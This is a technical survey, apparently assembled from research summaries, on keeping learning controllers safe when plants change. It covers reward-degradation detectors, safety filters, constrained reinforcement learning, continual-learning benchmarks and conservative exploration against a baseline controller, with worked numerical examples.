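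Each of 64 runs contained five incidents in which the actuator gradually weakened and then recovered, 320 in all. The recoverable-region monitor had to predict whether the reward would fall below a failure threshold in the next 240 steps. Its average precision was 0.59, compared with 0.36 for a monitor that tracked falling returns. Average precision is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over progressively more sensitive alarm thresholds. The recoverable-region monitor gave 83 steps of warning on average, compared with 6 for the return monitor.

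Switching to the backup helped only when the warning came early. Average reward was 0.994 when the recoverable-region monitor triggered the switch, 0.458 when the return monitor triggered it after returns had already fallen, and 0.460 with no switching.

Malenfant fixed the thresholds and the comparison before the 64 runs, and chose the return monitor because it had performed best of six simple alternatives in earlier runs. But the recoverable-region monitor also used the plant's equation, apart from b, and the size of possible disturbances, while the return monitor used only the reward. The controllers were fixed formulas, not learnt policies. The result is strong evidence for monitoring capacity when engineers have a good model, but the formula does not carry over to a neural-network policy on a plant with hundreds of states.

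### The CUSUM rule

Whatever the signal, a detector has to separate a lasting fall from ordinary noise. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, does this by adding up small shortfalls:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + (μ − x_t)/σ − k).

Here x_t is the total reward of episode t, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of episode totals in normal operation. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in S. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

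Suppose μ = 100, σ = 10 and k = 0.25. Episodes with rewards of 103, 96, 92, 97 and 90 give S = 0, 0.15, 0.70, 0.75 and 1.50. None of these rewards is unusual on its own, but a long run of such shortfalls would trigger an alarm.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of episodes until an alarm:

(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with b = h + 1.166.

Δ is the average change in S per episode before the rule cuts S off at zero. In normal operation, Δ = −0.25. After a fall of half a standard deviation, Δ = 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. For h = 5, b is 6.166. The formula then gives (21.8 − 3.08 − 1)/0.125 = 142 episodes to a false alarm and (0.05 + 3.08 − 1)/0.125 = 17 episodes to detection.

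| Threshold h | False alarm, on average | Detecting a fall of 0.25σ | Fall of 0.5σ | Fall of 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 142 episodes | 38 | 17 | 3 |
| 8 | 738 episodes | 84 | 29 | 5 |

For a heating controller with one episode a day, h = 5 gives a false alarm about every five months and detection in two and a half weeks. With h = 8, false alarms come about every two years and detection takes four weeks. These are averages. False alarms arrive irregularly, and the chance of at least one in any 50 episodes is about 30 per cent at h = 5 and about 7 per cent at h = 8.

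The figures also hold only if μ is exact. An estimate from 100 episodes typically has an error of about 0.1σ. If the estimate is too high by that amount, false alarms at h = 5 come every 78 episodes instead of every 142.

For a policy that is still learning, μ changes. If learning raises the average reward from 100 to 110 and damage later lowers it to 105, a rule that still uses μ = 100 will almost never raise an alarm. Recalculating μ from recent episodes solves this, but a slow decline then lowers μ along with the reward and can go undetected.

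### Rewards within an episode

The CUSUM figures also assume that the measurements are independent. Rewards at successive steps are seldom independent, because a robot that is stumbling now will probably still be stumbling at the next step. Suppose an engineer applies the rule to every step to get faster alarms, and the rewards come in runs of ten equal values. A run at 0.75 standard deviations below the mean adds 10 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 5 to S. In a normal distribution, 23 per cent of values are below that level, so nearly one run in four would trigger a false alarm by itself at h = 5. False alarms would come at least once every 44 steps on average, instead of every 142.

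*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) found that rewards in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, stayed correlated for hundreds of steps and that their variance changed during the episode. Testing only episode totals avoids the problem of correlated steps if the episodes are independent. However, it delays every decision until an episode ends and gives noisy steps the same weight as less noisy ones.

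Their test starts from a reference set of episodes recorded while the policy worked properly. These supply the mean reward at each step and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each step's reward and its covariance with every other step's. For recent rewards x, the test computes the weighted sum

s = 1ᵀΣ⁻¹x,

where 1 is a vector of ones, and raises an alarm if s is too low. Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same rate of false alarms detects more if the rewards are jointly normal and the fall is equal at every step. Without normality, the test is still at least as powerful as the plain mean when the record is long.

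An episode with two independent steps shows why the weighting helps. The rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a fault lowers both means by 1. The plain sum falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weights in s are 1 and 0.01, so the weighted sum falls by 1.01 and has a standard deviation of about 1. Measured in standard deviations, this fall is about five times as large. Plain sums would need about 25 times as many episodes to detect the fault equally well.

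In this example, the plain sum would do better if it included only the first step, where the fall is a full standard deviation. The same thing happened in HalfCheetah, where in some cases standard tests detected degradation more often from the first 100 steps than from one or even ten full 1,000-step episodes, because the later rewards were noisier.

The weighted sum can miss some falls in reward. If only the second reward falls, by 10, the plain sum falls by about one standard deviation but the weighted sum falls by only 0.1 standard deviations. Greenberg and Mannor therefore add a test for partial falls, which applies the same weighting but sums only the steps with the worst results. A mixed version runs this test in parallel with two standard tests, and was the only version that coped with every simulated fault.

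### Controlling false alarms

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely, even if each test rarely errs. Greenberg and Mannor set the threshold with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data by resampling old data. They draw whole episodes at random from the reference set and join them into an artificial stretch of normal operation. Keeping the episodes whole preserves the correlations within them.

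The computer then runs every planned test along this artificial stretch, including tests in the middle of episodes, and records the most alarming result. After many repetitions, it sets the threshold so that only 5 per cent of the artificial stretches would trigger an alarm. The same procedure works for several tests in parallel, such as one covering the last 5 episodes and another covering the last 50.

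In experiments with three simulated robots and pendulums, the false alarm rate was close to the intended 5 per cent per 30 or 50 episodes. When the penalty for using force on the pendulum rose, the new tests always detected the fall in reward, usually within a few episodes. A test of the plain mean missed it even when the penalty had tripled. In HalfCheetah, the short record was enough to detect a 30 per cent rise in the penalty quickly, but detecting a 10 per cent rise required the long record.

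The main restriction is that the policy must be fixed and the normal episodes must be independent draws from the same distribution. In a blog post on the work, Greenberg suggests recording the reference set in the test period before a product goes on sale. On HalfCheetah, the test needed about 300 reference episodes for reasonable results. A building with one episode a day would take ten months to record that many. The seasons would change over that time, so a January test against this reference might flag winter weather as a fault. Engineers could correct the rewards for weather first, but the reference set would still become obsolete if the policy kept learning.

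### A detector for a policy that is still learning

When both the policy and the plant can change, either could cause a fall in reward. *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri, 2020) addresses this with a detector called NSD-RL, which takes episodes from two learning iterations and uses each batch to estimate how the same policy would perform. If the plant has not changed, both estimates have the same expected value.

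The method reweights rewards by importance sampling. If the common policy chooses an action with probability p and the policy that collected the data chose it with probability q, the reward for that action gets a weight of p/q. Suppose action A pays 10 and action B pays nothing. The old policy chose A 80 per cent of the time and the new one chooses it 50 per cent of the time, so average reward falls from 8 to 5 with no change in the plant. Let the common policy choose A with probability 0.683. The two estimates are then

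- old data: 0.8 × (0.683/0.8) × 10 = 6.83
- new data: 0.5 × (0.683/0.5) × 10 = 6.83.

The two estimates agree, so the detector attributes the fall in reward to the policy. If A now gave a reward of only 6, the second estimate would be 4.1, evidence that the plant or the reward had changed. NSD-RL is designed to detect degradation caused by the environment but not harm from the learner's own updates, so a collapsing policy needs a separate alarm.

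The probability 0.683 comes from a formula that keeps the weights moderate. For discrete actions, the common policy's probability for each action is proportional to

p_old · p_new / (p_old + p_new).

In a simple test problem, a bootstrap test designed to give false positives 5 per cent of the time gave them 17 per cent of the time when the common policy was badly chosen. When the two learning policies were very different, no common policy worked, and the test almost never reported a difference.

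NSD-RL repeats the comparison as learning continues. A counter goes up by one when a test detects a difference and down by one when it does not, but never below zero. The method raises an alarm when the counter reaches a threshold, which was 3 in the experiments. If each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of detecting a difference that isn't there, the first false alarm comes after about 8,000 tests on average.

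Canonaco and colleagues tested the detector on simulations of a pendulum and a car climbing out of a valley, in which the velocity reading drifted from its true value. In 50 runs of each of several settings, the detector found every change and raised no false alarms, with an average delay of 3.7 to 4.8 learning iterations. Each iteration used 100 episodes, so the delay was roughly 370 to 480 episodes, which would be more than a year at one episode a day.

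The policy's learning rate was also 500 times lower during monitoring than in normal training, so that successive policies would stay similar enough to compare. After an alarm, the system restored the normal rate and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients. Monitoring started only after the policy had converged, and each run had only 50 iterations of normal operation before the change, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that there would be none over months of service.

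### Bayesian change detection in BAPR

A detector can also adjust the controller's caution by degrees, without waiting for a yes-or-no alarm. *BAPR* (Zhang and Zheng, 2026) does this with Bayesian online change detection, which maintains a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last change. In its model, each step either lengthens the run by one or, with a small fixed probability, starts a new one. The method gives more weight to run lengths under which the latest measurement was likely.

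BAPR measures surprise with a score that combines shifts in reward with changes in the disagreement between several value networks. Unlike the usual method, it also assumes that surprise varies more when the run length is long. If the standard deviation is 1 for a short run and 2 for a long one, a surprise of 3 is about 15 times as likely under the long run. A sudden change therefore raises the average run length, and the system responds when that value rises above its recent average. The run length no longer estimates when the plant last changed.

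After a likely change, the controller keeps what it has learned but favours actions on which its value networks agree. It relaxes this caution as evidence accumulates. Computer-checked proofs show that an idealised version of the value update converges if the estimated probabilities stay fixed during each update.

In one run of a simulated ant robot whose gravity, mass and joint damping switched 22 times, the detector caught 13 switches, with a median delay of 13 training iterations. It did not respond to the other nine within 50 iterations. Zhang and Zheng also removed parts of the system in HalfCheetah to see what each contributed.

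| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Complete BAPR | 17,862 |
| Without change detection | 14,152 |
| With a simple rule triggered by falling reward | 12,279 |
| Without the module that recognises conditions | 9,392 |

The complete version had five training runs and the others had three, and returns varied widely between runs. The gain from change detection is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The module that recognises the current conditions made a clearer difference, but it was trained using simulator labels that identified those conditions.

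### Diagnosing the cause

The right response depends on whether the plant, a sensor or the learner has changed. Restoring old parameters won't fix a broken boiler, and adapting to a faulty thermometer makes the rooms colder. Canonaco and colleagues leave this diagnosis to future work. Diagnosis usually requires an extra measurement, taken with only one part of the system changed. For the heating controller, three tests could separate three common causes.

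| Test | Weak boiler | Thermometer 2 °C too high | Damaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the valve by a set amount and measure the temperature rise | Smaller than at installation | Same as at installation | Same as at installation |
| Compare with a second thermometer | Readings agree | Readings differ by 2 °C | Readings agree |
| Run an earlier version of the policy | No full recovery | No full recovery | Recovery |

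The first test works because a constant thermometer error cancels out of a temperature difference. The error would not cancel if the thermometer registered only 0.8 °C for each real degree, and a healthy boiler would then look 20 per cent weaker. Checking against the second thermometer shows whether the thermometer or the boiler is at fault. The test also needs weather similar to that during the original measurement, and it disturbs the plant while it runs.

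Some checks can be done without disturbing the plant. Engineers can run the plant model saved at installation on recent data. If it still predicts the readings well, the plant and sensors have probably not changed, and the learner is the most likely cause of any degradation. A large error is ambiguous, because the learner may have moved the plant into conditions that the model never covered. Engineers can also feed recorded observations to an old copy of the policy and compare its actions with those of the current policy. This shows how the policy has changed, but not whether the change was harmful.

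Running the old policy or comparing side by side with the baseline controller gives more direct evidence, but takes time. With 32 independent episodes of each policy, the difference between their averages has a standard error of a quarter of the standard deviation across episodes. A fall of half a standard deviation would then be only two standard errors, which is barely enough to attribute the fall to the updates.

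Diagnosis is much faster when engineers know the possible faults beforehand. A later version of BAPR handles actuators whose directions can reverse in four known combinations. It compares the observed motion with what each combination would produce, then corrects the commands. In HalfCheetah it identified the right combination 98.6 per cent of the time, with a median delay of three steps after a switch. On a simulated two-joint arm, combining evidence over time raised identification accuracy from 51 to 81 per cent but did not measurably improve control.

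Zhang and Zheng say that extending this version to arbitrary changes in the plant would require a different mechanism. This version assigns probabilities only to the four known combinations, and these always add up to one, so it would still treat a worn joint as one of the four. To catch other faults, engineers would also have to check whether the best-fitting combination predicts the motion well.

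## How can exploration be kept within safe limits when conditions change?

Detecting a change and finding its cause can take weeks. In the meantime, the learner keeps trying actions whose results it can no longer predict well, so limits on exploration have to protect the plant. Learners usually meet limits that apply on average, such as a yearly allowance for emissions, by changing what the policy learns. Limits that apply at every step, because a single breach can burst a pipe, need a check on each action before it reaches the plant.

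### Limits that hold on average

In a constrained decision process, each step has a cost C(s, a) as well as a reward, for instance 1 if a robot exceeds its speed limit and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return, J_C(π) is the expected sum of discounted costs, and d is the limit. Because the limit applies to an expectation, it permits rare but serious breaches. Suppose d = 25 and there is no discounting. A policy that speeds for 250 steps in one run out of ten, and never in the other nine, meets the limit exactly.

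Lagrangian methods put a price λ on cost. They train the policy to maximise J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), and after each batch of experience they adjust the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d)).

The multiplier λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this is integral control, the I in PID. Because λ keeps rising while the cost is too high, it peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit. The high λ then pushes the cost well below the limit, which makes λ fall until the cost climbs back over. In one of their simulated tasks, this cycle continued throughout training.

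The same rule responds slowly to a change in the plant, because only excess cost can raise λ. Suppose α = 0.01 and a worn machine needs a λ that is 2 higher than before. The accumulated excess, minus any shortfall on steps below the limit, must then reach 2/0.01 = 200 before λ is high enough. Stooke and colleagues add terms for the current excess and for how fast the cost is rising. These terms damp the oscillation, and they greatly reduced violations in simulated robots. But both vanish once the cost settles at the limit, so any lasting rise in λ still has to come from accumulated excess.

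Constrained policy optimisation, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, introduced, applies the limit to every update. It uses data from the current policy π_k to predict the reward and cost of similar policies. Among those with a predicted cost of at most d, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward. "Similar" means that the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_k is at most δ. The cost of the new policy then satisfies

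J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)²,

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest effect on expected cost, in any one state, of choosing actions by the new policy instead of the old one.

The method kept simulated walking robots within their limits, but the guarantee is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 140. The bound also compares two policies on the same plant. If the plant changes after the learner has collected its data, the prediction starts from a cost that is no longer correct.

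### Limits that hold at every step

A safety filter sits between the learner and the actuators. It passes on each proposed action unless the action could lead to a breach of the safety limits. It then substitutes a safe action, usually one as close to the original as possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out during a hard turn in May 2016. The jet fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds before its ground-collision avoidance system levelled the wings and pulled up.

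Such a filter works the same way whether a pilot or a neural network proposes the action. Engineers therefore don't need to verify it again each time the policy changes, which makes filters attractive for controllers that keep learning. However, a change in the plant can invalidate the filter.

A filter has to account for future states as well as the current one. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains the states that break no limit, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the controller can obey the limits indefinitely. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because it can't stop in time. Three common filters account for future states in different ways.

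| Filter | Rule | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Shield | Replace any action that is not permitted in the current state | A model, often with a finite list of states, of which actions can lead to a breach |
| Control barrier function | Let the safety margin shrink by no more than a set fraction per step | An equation for the next state, and a margin for which some action always obeys the rule |
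| Predictive safety filter | Allow an action only if a plan exists that continues from it within the limits and ends in a known safe region | A model that is accurate over the whole plan, and a safe region for it to end in |

The model can also be learned from past records. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained a network to estimate how well each action would perform in a simulated chemical reactor, then adjusted the policy's actions towards those with better estimates. This method needs no equations for the reactor, but its estimates would become outdated if the reactor changed.

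If a safety filter changes an action, the learner should record the action that the plant received. Otherwise it links the dangerous action it proposed to the harmless result of the replacement, and learns to treat the dangerous action as safe.

### A tank with a stronger heater

Suppose a tank must stay below 90 °C and is now at 80 °C. Its margin is h = 90 − 80 = 10 °C. For a plant controlled in steps, AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues (2026), in *LBA-CBF*, give a barrier rule equivalent to

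h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now).

Here γ is the fraction of the remaining margin that one step may use, not the discount factor. The learner's chosen action is full heat, which the filter reduces to the most the rule allows. But the heater is now 1.3 times as strong as it is in the filter's model.

| γ | Predicted rise | Actual rise | Temperature reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 °C | 13 °C | 93 °C |
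| 0.5 | 5 °C | 6.5 °C | 86.5 °C |

To find the general condition for a breach, let g be the gain error, the heater's actual strength divided by its modelled strength. The filter allows a predicted rise of γh, so the tank actually warms by gγh. The margin that remains is

h(next) = h − gγh = (1 − gγ)h.

This is negative, and the tank breaches its limit, exactly when gγ > 1. With g = 1.3, any γ above 0.77 leads to a breach. With γ = 0.5, the tank stays within its limit even if the heater is up to twice as strong as modelled. The same condition applies at every step, so with g = 1.3 and γ = 0.5 the tank continues to 88.8 °C and 89.6 °C without crossing 90 °C. A smaller γ also slows the heating. With a correct model, γ = 1 brings the tank to 90 °C in one step, while γ = 0.5 brings it to 85 °C, then 87.5 °C, then 88.75 °C.

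If the model's error stays the same size near the limit, a smaller γ makes the breach worse. Suppose the heater behaves as modelled, but a nearby pipe adds 1 °C per step that the model leaves out. If the filter can also call for cooling, the margin follows h(next) = (1 − γ)h − 1 and settles at −1/γ, so the tank ends up at 91 °C with γ = 1 and at 92 °C with γ = 0.5. To prevent this, the filter must subtract the largest expected disturbance from the predicted margin.

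### How safe sets go out of date

In the tank example, the limit was still right and only the predicted effect of an action was wrong. A change can also make the safe set wrong. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) explains that weaker actuators, larger disturbances and new obstacles shrink the true safe set, so an old set labels some dangerous states as safe. Changes that enlarge the true safe set leave the old one safe but more cautious than necessary.

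A car's stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. If brake wear halves the deceleration, the car needs 50 metres. The safe set calculated before the wear still includes the car when it is 30 metres from a wall, although it can no longer stop in time.

Tonkens and colleagues recalculate the safe set while the robot runs. They store a safety value for each point on a grid of states and update it repeatedly, assuming the best action and the worst disturbance. In the cautious version of their method, a harmful change triggers a phase in which values can only fall. The set shrinks until every state left in it has an action that keeps the robot inside. It can expand again to regain performance only after that. The number of states wrongly labelled safe never rises while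 conditions stay fixed.

On ground vehicles and a quadcopter, the method adapted in real time to new obstacles and wind. But the robot has to detect the change first. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and according to the paper, such calculations are usually limited to fewer than six. The method is meant for conditions that change occasionally and then stay fixed. It can't help a plant that is already outside the new safe set when the change happens, like the car 30 metres from the wall.

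### Widening or re-estimating the model

One way to prepare a filter for change is to widen the range of plants it allows for. If the tank's heater might be up to 1.5 times as strong as modelled, a filter with γ = 1 can limit the predicted rise to 10/1.5 = 6.7 °C. With the heater at 1.3 times its modelled strength, the tank reaches 88.7 °C. If the heater is normal, the tank reaches only 86.7 °C, and more data cannot recover the unused margin while the range stays fixed.

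Some adaptive filters narrow the range of strengths they account for as measurements accumulate. AL-Sunni and colleagues point out that the standard version, which assumes constant parameters, never widens the range again. After a year of normal operation, such a filter might account only for strengths between 0.95 and 1.05, and a later rise to 1.3 would fall outside that range.

The LBA-CBF filter keeps a bank of models and scores each one by its squared prediction errors over a short recent window. It retains every model whose score is within a tolerance η of the best, and allows only actions that satisfy the barrier rule for all the retained models. Actions must therefore satisfy the rule for only the best model when η = 0, and for every model in the bank when η is large enough.

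Suppose the bank contains models of the tank with heater strengths of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and heat that should have warmed the tank by 5 °C has warmed it by 6.5 °C. The three models predict 5, 6 and 7 °C, so the last two fit equally well. If the tank is back at 80 °C and γ = 1, a filter that uses only the 1.2 model will let it reach 90.8 °C. A filter that keeps both must also satisfy the 1.4 model, so the tank stops at 89.3 °C.

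The safety proof holds only if the bank contains a model at least as pessimistic as the real plant and η is large enough to keep that model. The filter cannot detect that the heater is stronger until the heater has run. With γ = 1, that first step would have taken the tank from 80 to 93 °C, so even with re-estimation, the filter needs some caution built in beforehand.

Al-Sunni and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor with 30 per cent extra mass, which flew between obstacles while the wind repeatedly reversed. They tested each filter from 26 starting positions.

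| Filter | Flights without a collision | Flights that were safe and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive, with a narrowing range | 88% | 88% |
| Two other adaptive filters | 69% and 62% | 62% each |
| Fixed worst-case range | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% |

The worst-case filter had a perfect safety record only because the quadrotor left the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. With the three rival adaptive filters, every collision happened after no permitted action satisfied all the rules and the software applied the original command. The comparison also favoured LBA-CBF because its models included the extra mass and the three rivals' models did not.

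On a real palm-sized drone flying in wind from a fan, the LBA-CBF filter chose among 250,000 models and kept the drone within the limit in all eight flights. With a fixed model, the same filter let the drone exceed the limit in six of eight flights. The filters were paired with conventional controllers, so these flights don't show how a learning controller would behave when the filter keeps changing its actions.

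### The Vanderbilt benchmarks

Filters need a model, but many learners have only a reward and a cost. Coursey and colleagues, at Vanderbilt University, tested how well such learners stay safe when conditions change. Their three tasks were:

- **HalfCheetah**, the running robot that loses and regains a leg, with a speed limit of 3.2 metres a second.
- **Ant**, a four-legged robot that loses both front or both back legs and later gets them back, with a speed limit of 2.6 metres a second.
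- **Safe Continual World**, a robot arm that closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the sequence, without tipping a mug of coffee in its way. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

The running robots had eight phases of a million steps each, and the arm had six phases of two million. Ordinary PPO ignored the costs. The three safe methods were constrained policy optimisation (CPO), PPO with a Lagrangian penalty, and the same Lagrangian method with PID control. Experience replay and PPO with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) aimed only to reduce forgetting. EWC protects weights that mattered in earlier conditions.

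Coursey and colleagues added two methods of their own. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Cost-Fisher EWC leaves the reward unchanged but gives less protection to weights associated with costly behaviour.

The results below are averages over five random seeds. Reward is measured over the last 20 episodes of each condition. Forgetting is the fraction of the reward gained in a condition that the learner has lost by the time that condition returns. For the running robots, cost counts violations of the speed limit.

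| Method | HalfCheetah reward | Forgetting | Cost | Ant reward | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 0.02 | 9,181 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 2,709 | 0.30 | 886 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 2,676 | 0.00 | 1,010 |
| PID-Lagrangian PPO | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 2,689 | 0.01 | 801 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 3,645 | 0.01 | 11,062 |
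| Experience replay | 505 | 0.17 | 667 | – | – | – |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 2,690 | 0.05 | 312 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 0.01 | 11,209 |

Safe EWC had the lowest cost on both robots and earned rewards similar to those of the safe methods. Its lead is clear on Ant, but on HalfCheetah its cost had a standard deviation of 452, larger than the average, so its advantage over CPO could be chance. Experience replay had a low cost mainly because it learned to run so slowly, and it ran out of memory on the other two tasks. The low forgetting on Ant also makes the methods look better than they are, since most were still improving near the end and had learned little that they could forget.

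A damaged robot can easily keep to a speed limit. Under PPO, HalfCheetah's cost was about 20,000 when intact, but about 900 without its front leg and 1,200 without its back leg. The robot arm was a harder test because it had to reach past the mug to do its job.

| Method | Success rate | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 12% | 0.03 | 55,758 |
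| PID-Lagrangian PPO | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 79% | 0.51 | 126,259 |

PID-Lagrangian PPO had the lowest safety cost but almost never completed a task, so its forgetting score means little. Safe EWC was the safest method that could do any of the work, but it succeeded in only 14 per cent of attempts, compared with 85 per cent for CPO. Most of Safe EWC's successes came from pushing the button, which it managed in 39 per cent of attempts. It closed the tap in 3 per cent and never closed the drawer.

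CPO's costs surged when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They surged again when the button task returned later in the sequence. CPO had evidently learned to protect the mug only as part of each task, and forgot how to do so when it forgot the task. Safe EWC's costs did not surge in this task, but that may be partly because it rarely completed the task and so disturbed the mug less.

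Cost-Fisher EWC, which protects weights linked to safe behaviour, was about as unsafe as PPO with ordinary EWC. Coursey and colleagues also tried adding Safe EWC's cost penalty to the training loss instead of the reward, but the results matched those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. The penalty probably had no effect because a recorded cost doesn't depend on the policy's current parameters, so adding it to the loss gives no gradient.

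The learners were given the time of each task change, which a controller in the field would have to detect itself. EWC needs this information because it stores a copy of the weights at the end of each task. The limits also applied only to averages, so none of these results shows that a method can stay within a limit at every step.

### Constraints that change with the conditions

All the learners at Vanderbilt worked with fixed limits. Tomashevskiy's LILAC+, from May 2026, adapts the constraints themselves to current and forecast conditions. In its simulated motorway merge, an action has to pass three tests:

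- **Context.** The required gaps and the permitted closing speed depend on the current and forecast traffic.
- **Speed of adaptation.** The limits tighten when ρ, the required speed divided by the achievable speed, rises above 1.
- **Remaining budget.** The cost of the action must stay below a threshold τ, calculated from what is left of the total cost allowance.

The budget test turns a limit on total cost into a limit on each step. With budget B left for N more steps, the threshold is

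τ = (B/N) / (1 + aR + b · max(0, ρ − 1)),

where R is the predicted risk and the designers choose a and b. Suppose a budget of 12 remains for 60 steps, which allows 0.2 per step. If R = 1, ρ = 1.5, a = 0.5 and b = 1, the divisor is 2 and the threshold falls to 0.1. If an action fails any test, a shield replaces it with a permitted action or a cautious fallback.

| Method | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
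|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 165.10 | 177.56 | 1,857 |
| Fixed constraints | 4.76 | 119.48 | 2,024 |
| Adaptive constraints | 1.55 | 109.70 | 1,913 |

Fixed constraints removed 97 per cent of the violations. Adapting them removed two thirds of the rest but reduced the reward by another 8 per cent. The clearance score, which measures the safety buffer, was lower with adaptive constraints than with fixed ones. This suggests that LILAC+ added caution where needed instead of keeping a larger distance everywhere.

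*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, July 2026) follows up on LILAC+, which read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator, by training a network to infer them from recent transitions. The system looks at earlier changes after which violations soon returned to an acceptable level, and uses them to estimate how large a change the learner can handle. If the forecast change is larger than that, the system tightens the shield, penalises risky actions in the reward, or does both.

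Violations occurred mainly just after a change in traffic conditions. But the conditions had a 50 per cent chance of switching at every step, so each condition lasted only two steps on average. No learner can retrain its policy in two steps, so the experiment tests the value of anticipating a change more than it tests whether a learner can adapt to one safely.

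## How can a learner be kept from doing worse than the controller it replaced?

A learner can obey every safety limit and still run a building less efficiently than the PID controller it replaced. Preventing this requires a separate limit on how far the learner's performance may fall below the PID controller's. That limit has to allow for some loss, because exploration makes it unavoidable.

### A budget for exploration

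Conservative exploration sets such a limit. After any number of episodes t, the policies that have run must satisfy

J(π_1) + … + J(π_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · J(π_b),

where J is expected reward per episode, π_b is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the operator is willing to lose.

Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 100 per episode and α = 0.05. The rule requires an average of at least 95, so each baseline episode adds 5 to a budget for exploration. After 19 baseline episodes the total reward is 1,900, which is also the minimum the rule requires after 20 episodes (0.95 × 20 × 100). The learner can therefore risk one episode that earns nothing. A policy certain to earn at least 60 would use at most 35 of the budget, which seven baseline episodes can supply. Once the learner earns more than 95 per episode, its own episodes also add to the budget.

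The learner doesn't know beforehand how much reward a new policy will earn, so in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) it makes two estimates from the same data. It uses the optimistic estimate to choose a policy to try and the pessimistic one to check whether the budget allows it. If the budget doesn't, the learner runs the baseline instead. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also considers checking the rule only at fixed times, such as every few days, which allows the total to fall below the limit between checks.

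Returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget immediately. If an exploratory policy has let a building go cold, the baseline will earn less than 100 while it warms the rooms. Garcelon and colleagues conclude that a reinforcement learner must be more cautious than a bandit learner, whose actions don't affect later states.

### Why the rule uses expected reward

Garcelon and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee the reward actually earned, though operators might prefer such a guarantee, because even the best policy can be unlucky. Suppose the best policy averages 102 per episode and the baseline 100, and both vary independently with a standard deviation of 10. After one episode, there is about a 31 per cent chance that the best policy has earned less than 95 per cent of the baseline's reward. An allowance for luck would have to grow with √t, making the rule looser over time.

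Averaging over all the policies the learner might have chosen with different luck doesn't work either, because a single run provides no data on the ones it didn't choose. Garcelon and colleagues therefore treat the sequence of policies that ran as fixed and require it to earn enough on average. Their algorithm meets this requirement throughout learning with high probability.

### A limit for every episode

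A learner can earn a good total reward and still have some very bad episodes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, require the expected reward of every episode to stay above a threshold γ, set κ below the baseline's expected reward. For example, if the baseline's expected reward is 100 and κ = 5, then γ = 95.

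Saving up a budget no longer helps, so the StepMix algorithm combines policies within an episode. At first it might run the baseline for most of the episode and the new policy only for the last few steps. The new policy's share grows as its pessimistic estimate improves. A second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses one policy at random for the whole episode. If the pessimistic estimates are 60 for the new policy and 99 for the baseline, it runs the new policy about 10 per cent of the time, since 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 99 ≈ 95. EpsMix meets the threshold only on average over the random choice, so an episode that uses the new policy may fall below it.

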